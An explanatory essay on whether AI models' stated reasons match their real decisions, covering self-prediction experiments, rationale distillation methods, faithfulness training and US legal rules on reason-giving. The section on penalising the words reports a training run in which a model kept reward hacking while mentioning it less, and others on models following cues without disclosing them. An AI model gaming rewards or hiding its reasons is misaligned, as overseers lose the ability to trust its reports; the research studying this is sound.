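The target's copy beat both Qwen and the much larger Llama on both scores, though the large Llama tied with it on a third measure. But the earlier Llama did as well as the copy, so the advantage extends to models that are internally similar to the target. Li and colleagues measured this similarity by comparing the models' internal states on the same text. It was about 97% for the earlier Llama, 85% for the chat version, 21% for the large one and 0.1% for Qwen. Every explainer received the pattern it had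 to describe, so Qwen had the information, but encoded in an unfamiliar way. This is a smaller disadvantage than the definition of privileged access implies.

The second kind of fact comes from activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one input into another. For example, the researchers give the target model "Paris is the capital of", but replace part of its internal state with the corresponding part from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the answer changes, and to what.

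The third kind comes from deleting part of the input. The target answers a multiple-choice question that includes a hint such as "The answer is B", and the explainer predicts what the target would answer without the hint. This is the closest of the three to an explanation in the usual sense, because it is about whether the hint affected the target's answer.

| Fact to predict | Target | Target's copy | Other model |
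|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Effect of patching | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Effect of deleting the hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Effect of deleting the hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% |

These scores require the explainer to name the exact answer. On the simpler task of predicting whether deleting the hint would change the answer, Llama's lead over Qwen shrank to about 3 points when Llama was the target (74.2 against 71.3, on a score that balances the two outcomes). Qwen kept a lead of 16.5 points here when it was the target. So much of Llama's advantage came from predicting which option it would choose without the hint, which a copy can work out by answering the question.

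Without training, Qwen correctly predicted the effect of deleting the hint only 8.9% of the time, so it didn't use any access it had to its own decision-making when asked.

Another experiment is better evidence that a model can detect its own internal state. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes how Lindsey (2025) altered a model's internal state by adding a pattern associated with writing in capitals, then asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. In some trials the model named the concept, which no one reading the prompt could have inferred. But detecting an inserted concept doesn't show that a model knows why it made a decision, such as refusing a loan.

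### Learning about oneself from facts about another model

Li and colleagues used a frozen target, so their results don't show whether a model can describe the decisions it makes after training. In *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B learned to predict how deleting a hint affected its original answers, while a second loss kept its current answers close to the originals. Its answers still changed somewhat, and where this made the description of its original behaviour wrong, Qwen's explanation matched its current behaviour 79% of the time. Without the second loss, Qwen's explanations fitted its old behaviour better than its new behaviour.

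Guo and colleagues then replaced Qwen's labels with ones measured on Llama-3.1-8B. The two sets agreed on only 53% of examples. Qwen's accuracy in explaining its own behaviour fell from 88% to 69%, but its explanations still matched its own behaviour better than they matched Llama's. Training on another model's explanations therefore doesn't always teach a student to describe that model. These labels differed from the rationales in ordinary distillation, however, because each recorded the effect of deleting the hint and about half were also true of Qwen.

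### Swapping in another model's explanation

The explanations so far were single facts in a fixed format. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested the free-text reasons that 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, gave for their own decisions. The models judged cases such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. A second model predicted their answer to a similar case from the same dataset, differing in at most two features. The score is simulatability as a share of the improvement that was possible:

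$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If an observer correctly predicts 80% of a model's decisions without explanations and 86% with them, the explanations raise accuracy by 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, a normalised gain of 30%.

Explanations made every model's answers easier to predict. The normalised gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 points of accuracy, averaged over five predictors. The gain was lowest on moral dilemmas (6.0%) and highest on diabetes (42.8%). Some of the shortfall arises because a model that answers inconsistently can't be predicted perfectly. For Qwen3-32B, which scored about 36%, an observer who knew its most likely answer to every question would have reached only 78%.

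About 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

Mayne and colleagues tested for privileged access by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

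| Model family | Gain with own explanation | Gain with swapped explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations helped the observer more than swapped ones in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points before rounding. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. The swapped explanations still preserved 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of what helped the observer was evidently available to any capable model that had reached the same answer.

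Part of the remaining difference may come from the reasoning trace. A model can consult its own trace when it explains its answer, and another model that hasn't seen the trace can't. An observer who read the trace could use it too, so this advantage wouldn't require access to anything hidden inside the model. The Gemma 3 models don't produce such traces, and they had the smallest advantage, at 1.7 points. That advantage was still statistically reliable, so the trace probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

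This comparison also favors the self-explainer more than Binder's does, because the other model was explaining its own answer and had not been trained on the decisions of the model it stood in for. An outside model trained on thousands of those decisions might have matched the self-explainer.

### Behaviour in ordinary use

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, gave the outsider that training. They sampled models' responses to tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had Claude look for unexpected behaviour and test possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a script that called a function with the values 10 and 2, and described the output as 2 to 9 when it was really 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when they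 were named "a" and "b".

These experiments became yes-or-no questions about whether an edit would change a specific behaviour. The answer was yes if the edit changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was at most 15 points. Qwen3-8B was trained on 36,824 of these questions about itself, each asked after one of its own responses. On new conversations, it distinguished true claims from false ones about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model that read the same text.

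The skill carried over to planted cues, which the training hadn't targeted. The test used stories in which users gave their own opinion of who was in the wrong. Before training, Qwen always said its verdict would change without the opinion. After training, it said this in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of the cases where it hadn't. For Opus, the figures were 67% and 12%.

Karvonen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 questions about their own behaviour and, separately, on the same number about each other's. The training worked, but neither model was better at predicting itself than the other model was at predicting it.

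Access to Gemma's internal states didn't help Opus either. Opus ranked a true claim about Gemma above a false one 81.4% of the time from the text alone, and 80.8% to 81.2% of the time with tools that read those states. One tool's output described the edited feature and the behaviour fairly often, but included a statement that the feature caused the behaviour in only 3 of the 479 cases where it did. The internal states may not contain the causal link in a readable form, or the tools may be too crude to find it.

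### Why the results differ

Li and Karvonen both compared Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B, so similarity between the models can't explain why only Li found an advantage. The difference in what the explainers had to predict is a more likely explanation. Li's explainers had to name a one-letter answer they hadn't seen, which a copy of the target can find by answering the question itself. Karvonen's explainers saw the target's full response and had to judge whether an edit would change how often some behaviour appeared. Simulating many long responses internally is much harder than answering one question, and Binder's models also failed on long outputs.

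This account doesn't explain why Qwen also beat Llama by a wide margin on Li's yes-or-no question. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may instead be fragile, or that models may first have to learn a target's general habits, which takes more data when the questions are varied. If the second explanation is right, a self-trained model would pull ahead with enough training, but nobody has yet shown this for ordinary conversations.

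Similarity between models matters more when deciding which explanations a student could safely imitate. The earlier Llama described its successor's internal patterns as well as the successor's own copy did, so explanations from a closely related teacher may lose very little accuracy even where those from an unrelated teacher lose a lot. But Li's result concerns internal patterns, and two related models can still weigh income and postcode differently.

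Suppose an applicant asks the postcode student whether it would have approved the loan at another address. Because the decision is a single word, the student might be able to predict it better than an outsider could. But training it to imitate the explanation "I decide on income" doesn't encourage it to use that ability. The applicant has to rely on the explanation, because only the bank can change the postcode and run the model again.

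## Which training methods tie the explanation to the decision?

Ordinary distillation rewards the postcode student for writing "I decide on income", however it decides. A developer who wants the explanation and the decision to match can change either one, and researchers have tried both. The training signal may come from the teacher's text, the student's own text or the student's measured behaviour, and this source largely determines what each method can achieve.

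### Making the answer follow the rationale

*SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to stop student models from ignoring their own rationales. Its 3-billion-parameter students learned from GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, on four sets of commonsense and general-knowledge questions.

One problem was that teachers often write empty rationales. Of 100 rationales that GPT-3 wrote for yes-or-no questions, 42% added nothing to the question and 37% didn't justify the answer. A student that copies such text has little reason to connect it with the answer. Wang and colleagues therefore changed how the teacher picks its words, using a technique called contrastive decoding. The teacher sees the correct answer *a*\* and writes the rationale one token at a time. It prefers tokens that become more probable because of that answer:

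$$t_i = \arg\max_t \left[ \log P(t \mid q, a^*, t_{<i}) + \log \frac{P(t \mid q, a^*, t_{<i})}{P(t \mid q, a', t_{<i})} \right]$$

Here *q* is the question, *t*₍<i₎ is the rationale so far, and *a′* is either a wrong answer or an empty string. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.5 whichever answer the teacher is given. Its score is log 0.5, or −0.69. A second token has a probability of 0.3 with the correct answer and 0.05 with the wrong one. Its score is log 0.3 + log 6, or about 0.59, so the teacher writes the second token.

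Asked whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries, the teacher wrote with ordinary decoding that the back is a part of the body and not a fruit. With contrastive decoding, it wrote that the spine supports the body, so a person with back pain couldn't pick strawberries. Human annotators judged that 48% of the ordinary rationales and 63% of the contrastive ones supported the answer, though their agreement with one another was only modest (0.26, where 0 is chance).

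The other problem was that a student can learn a direct link from question to answer and treat the rationale as decoration. To weaken that link, Wang and colleagues had the teacher write a rationale *r′* for a wrong answer *a′*, as if it were correct. The student then learned to give the wrong answer when it read the wrong rationale:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(r, a^* \mid q) \;-\; \log P(a' \mid q, r')$$

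The first term is ordinary imitation. The second covers only the answer tokens, so the student learns to follow the misleading rationale but not to write it. The same question now appears with two different answers, and the rationale shows which one to give.

To test the result, Wang and colleagues randomly replaced half the tokens in each student's rationale and had the student answer again. A student trained on human rationales lost as little as 1.1 points of accuracy on the commonsense questions, so it had mostly been ignoring its rationale. Accuracy fell more for students trained on contrastive rationales, and adding the second loss term made it fall further. All the students were about equally accurate with their rationales intact. Larger students were more accurate but relied less on their rationales, which fits the earlier evidence that models depend less on text they don't need.

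One weakness in the design is that each training example starts with a keyword marking it as factual or counterfactual, so a student could keep its shortcut for the factual examples and use the rationale only for the others. The improvement in ordinary use suggests that students didn't separate the two completely. The experiment with random tokens is better evidence than the higher simulatability Wang and colleagues also report, because their simulatability formula doesn't adjust for leakage and contrastive decoding is designed to pick words that point to the answer.

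The teacher is also given the answer before it writes its explanation. This caused serious problems in Lee and colleagues' mathematics experiments but no obvious harm here, perhaps because commonsense questions need little derivation.

### What produced the rationale?

The second term in SCOTT's loss strengthens only the link from rationale to answer. Nothing in it concerns why the student wrote that rationale.

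The loan model described earlier, which reads the postcode and then writes a one-sided account of the applicant's debts, would pass any test of this link. If an experimenter swapped its rationales for two applicants with identical finances but different postcodes, the decisions would swap too, even though the postcode had determined both original decisions. Even the two-network design of Camburu and colleagues has this gap. To detect the postcode's influence, the experimenter has to change the postcode and let the model write a new rationale.

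SCOTT would help more if the rationale had to state a fact anyone can check. If the student learns to follow "The income is low, so I refuse" and copies the income correctly from the form, it really does decide on income. But the method needs rationales that point to different answers, so it can't use "I decide on income", which the student writes in every case.

### Supervising features and internal states

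A developer who knows which features a decision should rest on can put that knowledge into the loss. Chan, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *KNIFE*, trace the aim of making models "right for the right reasons" to a 2017 paper by Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez. The explanations in that paper were measurements of how strongly each part of the input affects the output, not text. A simple penalty of this kind is:

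$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(a \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{i \in F} \left( \frac{\partial \log P(a \mid x)}{\partial x_i} \right)^2$$

*F* is a list of features the model shouldn't use, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The derivative measures how much the answer's probability would change if feature *i* changed slightly.

Unlike the imitation loss, this penalty can distinguish the income student from the postcode student when income and postcode always coincide. Both students give the same answers, but only the postcode student's answers are sensitive to the postcode. The developer doesn't need any new applications, but somebody has to suspect the postcode and list it. The student might then start relying on the street name instead. A derivative also describes only tiny changes, so a very confident student could have a small penalty and still reverse its decision when the postcode changes from B to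 A.

If the penalty works, the explanation "I decide on income" becomes true because the student's decision has changed. Developers often want this, but it doesn't teach the student to report anything about itself.

Chan and colleagues supervised internal states instead of features. In KNIFE, the teacher reads a question together with a rationale and learns to give the right answer. A mask prevents the part of the model that scores the answers from looking at the rationale directly, so any help from the rationale has to pass through the teacher's internal representations of the question's words. The student reads only the question and learns to reproduce the teacher's representations:

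$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \text{MSE}\big(e^S_j, e^T_j\big) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \text{MSE}\big(d^S_j, d^T_j\big)$$

Here *e* stands for the representations of the *n* question tokens and *d* for those of the *m* answer tokens. *S* and *T* mark the student and the teacher, and MSE is the average squared difference. The rationales in the table come from people.

| Student | Training | Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | Yes-or-no questions (StrategyQA) |
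|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million parameters | Answers only | 57.9% | 59.1% |
| | Rationale, then answer | 55.5% | 58.7% |
| | KNIFE | 61.5% | 60.5% |
| 770 million parameters | Answers only | 65.6% | 57.6% |
| | Rationale, then answer | 61.9% | 63.7% |
| | KNIFE | 68.7% | 63.8% |

The content of the rationales mattered, since accuracy was much lower when Chan and colleagues gave the teacher random tokens or rationales from other questions. On two other datasets, KNIFE brought no significant gain. It scored 56.1% against 62.0% for answer-only training on one, and 68.4% against 68.2% on the other. Chan and colleagues attribute this to the human-written rationales in these datasets, which mostly rephrase the question and answer.

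These scores measure accuracy, not faithfulness, and a KNIFE student doesn't write an explanation. Matching internal states is a stricter requirement than matching text, but a student can still reach the right state in the wrong way. If the teacher's state encodes "high income" and every high earner in the training data lives in postcode A, the student can produce that state from the postcode rather than from income.

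### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, leave the decision alone as far as possible and train the explanation to describe it. The reward comes from what the model does when its input changes. The training has five steps:

1. **Make pairs of questions.** In the cue version, the original question contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the counterfactual question is the same without it. In the general version, a language model writes a related question, for example by asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals. Every question has two options.
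2. **Run the model on both.** It writes a chain of thought and an answer each time.
3. **Score the original chain.** A simulator reads the original question, chain and answer, then predicts the model's answer to the counterfactual question. The chain counts as faithful if the prediction is right. The simulator also predicts without the chain, which shows whether the chain helped or misled it.
4. **Rewrite the failures.** An untrained copy of the model rewrites each unfaithful chain, in the cue version by stating outright that the cue influenced the answer. It has ten attempts to produce a chain from which the simulator predicts correctly. The original chain becomes a negative example.
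5. **Train the model.** Training makes the faithful chains more probable and the unfaithful ones less probable. Hase and Potts then repeat the process from step 2, for up to six rounds.

The loss for one example is:

$$\mathcal{L} = -R \,\log P(r^+, a^+ \mid x) \;-\; \lambda R \,\log\big(1 - P(r^-, a^- \mid x) + \epsilon\big)$$

The faithful chain and its answer are *r*⁺ and *a*⁺, and the unfaithful ones are *r*⁻ and *a*⁻. The constant ε keeps the logarithm finite, and λ is 0.4. The weight *R* is highest, at 5, for chains that change the simulator's prediction for better or worse. Hase and Potts also train the model on many of its own earlier responses to the counterfactual questions, which keeps its behaviour on those questions stable.

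One example is a law question. A man sets fire to waste paper in a restaurant toilet so that he can slip out without paying, and the model has to choose why he is guilty of arson. The prompt includes a sentence stating that Robert Sapolsky, a Stanford professor, favours option B. Without that sentence, Qwen3-235B chooses A. With it, the model's reasoning before training mentioned that Sapolsky works on neuroscience, gave a long legal argument for B, and suggested that his view reflected the same legal point. A search for his name would have counted this as mentioning the cue. After training, the reasoning supported A and then included the sentence "I will defer to his judgment and change my answer".

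The training doesn't discourage the model from deferring to a neuroscientist about arson. Hase and Potts deliberately take no position on which evidence a model should use, and ask only that the model's chain of thought state which evidence it used.

### How well the training works

For the cue version, Hase and Potts measure how well the simulator can tell when the cue changed the answer:

$$\text{score} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}}$$

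Recall is the share of influenced answers that the simulator labels correctly, and specificity is the same share for uninfluenced answers. With 70% recall and 90% specificity, the score is about 79%. A model that always attributed its answers to the cue would have perfect recall but zero specificity, so its score would be zero.

On general-knowledge questions, training raised the score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by about 35 points. On four other datasets, including professional law questions, it rose by 31 to 48 points. The simulator's score hardly changed when it saw only the answers, so the improvement came from the chains. The model also reported cues it hadn't seen in training. A smaller model, trained only on general-knowledge questions, improved from 25% to 72% on medical exam questions. Accuracy on the underlying tasks usually changed by at most a point or two.

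Models had some of this ability before training. When Hase and Potts told Qwen3-235B that a simulator would use its reasoning to predict its answers to other questions, its score rose by 11 points, compared with 36 points from training. Larger models weren't more faithful before training. The versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters both scored about 35% on unfamiliar cues, but training raised the smaller one to 61% and the larger one to 70%.

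Most of the efficiency came from rewriting. Hase and Potts compared it with pure reinforcement learning, in which the model writes eight chains per question and learns from the faithful ones. Rewriting reached a score of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning needed more than ten hours to do the same. On unfamiliar cues, rewriting reached 81% and reinforcement learning levelled off around 67%. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the average chain from 137 words to 187, while rewriting left it at 133. When a model's chains seldom mention a cue's influence, reinforcement learning has few good examples to strengthen, whereas rewriting supplies them directly.

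Verbalisation fine-tuning, an older method that Turpin and colleagues proposed in 2025, also rewrites chains. When a monitor fails to notice a cue's influence in a chain, a language model rewrites the chain to mention it, and the original model then trains on the rewritten text. Hase and Potts ran both methods on gpt-oss-120b. Their own method gained 27 points, while verbalisation fine-tuning gained 5. Their method identified more of the influenced answers and raised fewer false alarms.

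This comparison somewhat favours Hase and Potts's method, because it uses the same kind of simulator test that the method trains on. Still, there is good reason to expect a difference, because the older method, as Hase and Potts describe it, shows the model how to acknowledge a cue's influence but doesn't separately penalise it for citing a cue that had no effect.

### Where it fails

The gains are much smaller with general counterfactuals, where the questions differ in more varied ways. Simulator accuracy rose by about 2 points, and not always because the chains improved. The chain's contribution to the simulator's accuracy grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on the sentence-pair task and from 1.5 to 3 points on a set of questions about justice. On the law questions, the simulator improved because the model's answers became easier to predict, even for a simulator that couldn't see the chain. There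 was no gain on general-knowledge questions.

On legal questions, training taught the model to disclose that it was following a professor, but not to give reasons that show how it would decide the next case. The test set had only 320 law questions, too few to detect a very small improvement.

A further experiment by Hase and Potts suggests why general counterfactuals are hard. They moved the cue from the original question to the counterfactual one, so the model had to explain in advance how a cue would affect it. The model couldn't predict which cue would appear, so it ended up guessing. For example, its chain of thought might describe how it would treat a hidden comment when the next question contained a professor's opinion. An explanation can't cover every possible change to the input, so the training works best when the model can identify which features need explaining.

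Cues that argue against an option, such as a fake programmer's comment marking it as incorrect, are another weak point. These cues changed Qwen3-235B's answer 18% of the time, almost as often as ordinary cues did (22%). Training raised the score from 34% to 72% for ordinary cues, but only from 53% to 57% for these. The model fitted its training examples perfectly but still failed on new ones.

With two options, evidence against one is evidence for the other, so explaining these cases required no new logic from the model. Hase and Potts point to earlier findings that language models handle negation badly. Whatever the cause, the result is a bad sign for the loan model, because a refusal is usually based on something that counts against the applicant.

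The reward can also change the decisions that the chains are supposed to describe. A chain helps the simulator most when the cue has changed the answer, because a simulator that sees only the question and answer rarely guesses that this has happened. Giving more weight to helpful chains therefore encourages the model to follow the cue as well as to admit it. Hase and Potts chose a weight of 5 because it kept the rate of influence roughly constant in large models, and found that higher weights could raise it. A developer who doesn't track that rate could produce a model that flatters more, even though it is more honest about doing so.

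### Penalising the words

Hase and Potts change a model's wording, but they check the new wording against the model's behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the wording without such a check. A penalty for reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the developers didn't intend, accidentally reached the model's written reasoning.

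*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures showing that, over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of hacks grew by the same 26%, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. The model still discussed most of its hacks, but a reader of its reasoning would miss roughly four times as many as before.

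Penalising hacks that appear in the reasoning can teach a model to hide them. Suppose a hack scores 1 point, an honest attempt scores 0.6 on average, and the grader deducts 0.5 whenever it sees a hack in the reasoning. An open hack then scores 0.5, less than the average honest attempt, but a hack the model leaves out of its reasoning still scores 1. Training favours whatever scores highest, and leaving out a few words is probably easier to learn than solving the problem properly.

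One small run can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. But in a similar run, after Google had stopped showing the grader the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty, rather than long training in general, therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning hacking.

Reinforcement learning can weaken the link between explanation and decision even without a penalty on the text, because it can change a model's behaviour without changing what the model writes. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with GEPA, a method that improves the prompt. In three settings, the prompts that led to frequent hacking often described the hack in detail. Models that had learned to hack by reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their chains of thought, and mostly in passing.

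This makes sense if the optimisation changes only the prompt, because any new behaviour must then come from the prompt's text. A bank that improved its loan model this way might find the instruction "approve applicants from postcode A" in the prompt and delete it. But such a prompt describes a general policy, not the reason for one decision, and it may not mention a bias the model already had.

### What each signal could do for the postcode student

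| Method | Source of the signal | Likely effect on the postcode student |
|---|---|---|
| SCOTT | Teacher's text, including arguments for wrong answers | Its answer follows the income it writes down, but it may guess that income from the postcode |
| Penalty on features | Developer's list of forbidden features | It relies less on the postcode, if the postcode is on the list |
| KNIFE | Teacher's internal states | It may reproduce them from the postcode |
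| Verbalisation fine-tuning | Student's text, where a monitor misses a known influence | It admits to using the postcode, perhaps too often |
| Counterfactual Simulation Training | Student's answers to paired questions | It admits to using the postcode when the postcode changes the answer |
| Penalty on wording | Student's text alone | It stops mentioning the postcode and may go on using it |

The only way to find out that the student uses the postcode is to change the postcode and record what the student does, or to look inside the student, as in the training on internal facts described earlier. More text from the teacher wouldn't help, because the teacher doesn't use the postcode, and the student's own text doesn't help as long as the student writes "I decide on income" every time.

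Measuring behaviour this way needn't cost much. Hase and Potts estimate that a small version of their experiment, with 800 training questions, takes about two and a half hours and $6.25 of computing. That version raised a 20-billion-parameter model's score from 47% to 82%. Knowing what to change is harder. Their cue pairs test only influences that the experimenters had inserted, and training on those pairs didn't carry over to general counterfactuals. Hase and Potts also didn't compare ordinary distillation with their method on the same student, so nobody knows how well their method would correct a student that has already learned to imitate another model's explanations.

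If the repair worked, the student might write, "On income I would approve, but the applicant lives in postcode B, so I refuse." The bank could then use the same pairs of applications to train the decision, much as Xu and colleagues did with paired documents, until the postcode no longer affected it. If the bank instead penalised the student for writing that sentence, the student could learn to leave the postcode out of its explanations and keep refusing the same people.

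## What does the law require of a stated reason?

If a bank's loan model uses an applicant's postcode but leaves it out of its explanations, the bank may be breaking the law as well as misleading its customers. In the United States, the reasons a lender gives a refused applicant must be the ones it actually used. Many other legal duties to give reasons are looser, and a decision-maker can often meet them with a reason that would justify the decision, even if that reason played no part in it.

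### What reasons are for

Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, sort the purposes of legal reasons by who benefits. Having to write reasons should make the decision-maker think harder. Giving reasons also treats the person affected as someone who can understand and argue, and helps that person challenge the decision. Finally, it strengthens the legal system's authority, because outsiders can hold officials to account, accept decisions more readily and learn how to behave in future.

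American legislatures, courts and, for the most part, presidents have no general legal duty to explain their decisions, as Kochan (2026) notes in *The Declaration of Independence as Kindling the American Culture of Reason-Giving*. Hickman, Pierce and Walker (2026), in *Summer 2026 Update*, describe an order in which the US Supreme Court, without giving a reason, let the government end the protected status of Venezuelan nationals while the case continued.

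Some of these purposes depend on faithful reasons more than others. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs the reason that produced it, or she may spend months disproving something that didn't affect the decision. But a false reason can make a decision look legitimate just as well as a true one. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues see this as the main danger of AI-generated explanations, because they may build trust in a system while doing little for the people it judges.

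They also argue that a machine feels no social pressure from having to justify itself, so giving reasons can't improve its decisions the way it is supposed to improve a person's. That doesn't follow for models that write before they answer, because the writing can change the answer without social pressure. The benefit isn't fully established for people either. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, point out that earlier studies examined whether giving reasons reduces judges' biases, but not whether it makes judges less inclined to depart from formal legal rules.

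### A reason commits the person who gives it

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is more general than the decision it supports. In *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), he gives the example of a man who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast, which implies that he will carry one whenever rain is forecast. Similarly, a court that gives a reason in effect announces a rule for cases it hasn't yet seen. Other people rely on that rule, so the court is committed to following it, much as if it had promised to. The commitment is only presumptive, because the court may later find a relevant difference or a stronger reason on the other side.

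Schauer's example of a broken commitment is *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), in which the Supreme Court stopped state courts from enforcing private agreements that kept homes from buyers of particular races. It reasoned that private discrimination becomes an act of the state when the state's courts enforce it. That reason would also apply when a court enforces a racist will, or convicts someone of trespassing after the owner excluded them because of race. The Supreme Court never applied it that broadly. Lawyers call such a decision unprincipled, which suggests that the court didn't take its own reason very seriously.

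Chen and colleagues rely on the same inference when they test a model's explanations on counterfactual inputs, but consistency is better evidence about a model than about a judge. A judge can decide one case on a hunch, write down a rule to support it, and then follow the rule in the next case because it is on record. That consistency reveals little about how the judge made the first decision. A model with no access to its earlier explanation can't follow it in this way, so if its answers keep fitting the explanation, something in how it produces its answers probably accounts for that.

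Schauer observes that a broad reason restricts a court's freedom in cases it can't foresee, so a court may deliberately give a narrow one. A bank has a similar incentive to write "insufficient income for this product" instead of stating a threshold that other applicants could hold it to.

### Reasons given at the time of the decision

American courts pay closest attention to reasons when they review government agencies. In the leading case, the managers of a utility holding company bought preferred shares in it during a reorganisation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which had to approve the reorganisation, refused to let the managers convert these shares into stock in the new company as other shareholders could. It based this refusal on principles that it thought earlier court decisions had established.

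In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Supreme Court found that those principles didn't support the order and refused to uphold it on any other ground. Congress had entrusted this judgement to the SEC, so a court that supplied a better reason would have been making the SEC's decision for it. The SEC reconsidered and reached the same result, this time relying on its own experience with reorganisations and the purposes of the statute. In 1947 the Supreme Court upheld the new order and emphasised that an agency has to state its grounds clearly enough that judges don't have to guess at them.

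Later cases extended the rule. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a regulator had dropped a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts, because it expected manufacturers to fit belts that drivers could detach. It hadn't considered requiring airbags alone, and the Court wouldn't let the government's lawyers supply the missing argument. This was a large change from 1935, when, according to Shapiro and Murphy's *Arbitrariness Review Made Reasonable* (2016), a regulation survived this kind of challenge if anyone could reasonably conceive of facts that would support it.

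*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) applied the rule to reasons that an agency itself added later. The department had ended a programme that protected from deportation people brought to the country as children, and its stated reason was that the programme was unlawful. Nine months later, a new secretary added policy reasons. The Court held that the department could elaborate on its original reason or make a fresh decision, but couldn't defend the old decision with new reasons. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the people affected would have to contest reasons that kept changing, and the public couldn't be confident that those reasons were more than a convenient position for a lawsuit.

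This rule excludes only post hoc rationalisations that officials or their lawyers compose after announcing the decision. An agency can still choose the outcome first and then write its reasons, provided it does so before the announcement. The SEC may have done this in its second order, and nobody had to prove that the new reasons had led it to the same result. By analogy, a model that writes "Refused" and then a reason in the same reply would meet the timing requirement, because the applicant receives both together. Having the model write a new justification only after an applicant complained would be closer to what the Court rejected in *Regents*.

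### Critics of the timing rule

*Chenery Unmasked* argues that the ban on later reasons is too rigid, because relying on one is sometimes sensible. It says courts already evade the ban and are free to change it, since judges made it and the Constitution doesn't require it. The article quotes Judge Patricia Wald, who would have relaxed the ban before any other part of courts' review of agencies' reasoning. She was thinking of cases where the government's lawyers have a winning explanation that isn't in the original decision.

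Shapiro and Murphy are mainly concerned about delay, because agencies spend years writing impenetrable explanations to cover every question a judge might ask. They would let an agency rely on later reasons if those reasons use information the public had a chance to examine while the agency was making the rule. They point out that courts sometimes leave a badly explained rule in force while the agency repairs the explanation, which already amounts to accepting later reasons.

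According to the Federalist Society's *Panel Discusses Merits of Chenery*, Professor Merrill said the winning side in an ordinary appeal may defend a judgment on any ground the record supports. Professor Levin replied that the *Chenery* rule is sound because it limits agencies' power.

The critics' argument is strongest for general regulations, because someone who has to fit airbags mostly needs to know whether the rule makes sense, and a good reason discovered later can show that it does. The argument is weaker for a decision about one person. An applicant who learns a year later that some other reason would have justified the refusal still doesn't know what she should have done differently.

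The Supreme Court returned to the problem in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused to authorise two companies' flavoured liquids for e-cigarettes. It had told manufacturers that their marketing plans would be critical, but had not considered these companies' plans. The FDA argued that the error was harmless, because it had since considered very similar plans from other manufacturers and refused those products too.

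This is a counterfactual claim that the answer would have been the same if the input had included the plans. The Court didn't decide whether that was enough. A statute requires judges to take account of whether an error did any harm, while *Chenery* generally requires them to send a badly reasoned decision back to the agency. The Court said that sending a decision back would be pointless if the error clearly had no bearing on it. But the Court also endorsed Judge Henry Friendly's view that judges should generally send a decision back even when the agency might well reach the same result by other reasoning.

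The difference between those two situations also matters for models. An error does not affect a decision if it played no part in the process. The claim that the result would have been the same anyway is weaker, because two different processes can produce the same result, as the income and postcode students did in training.

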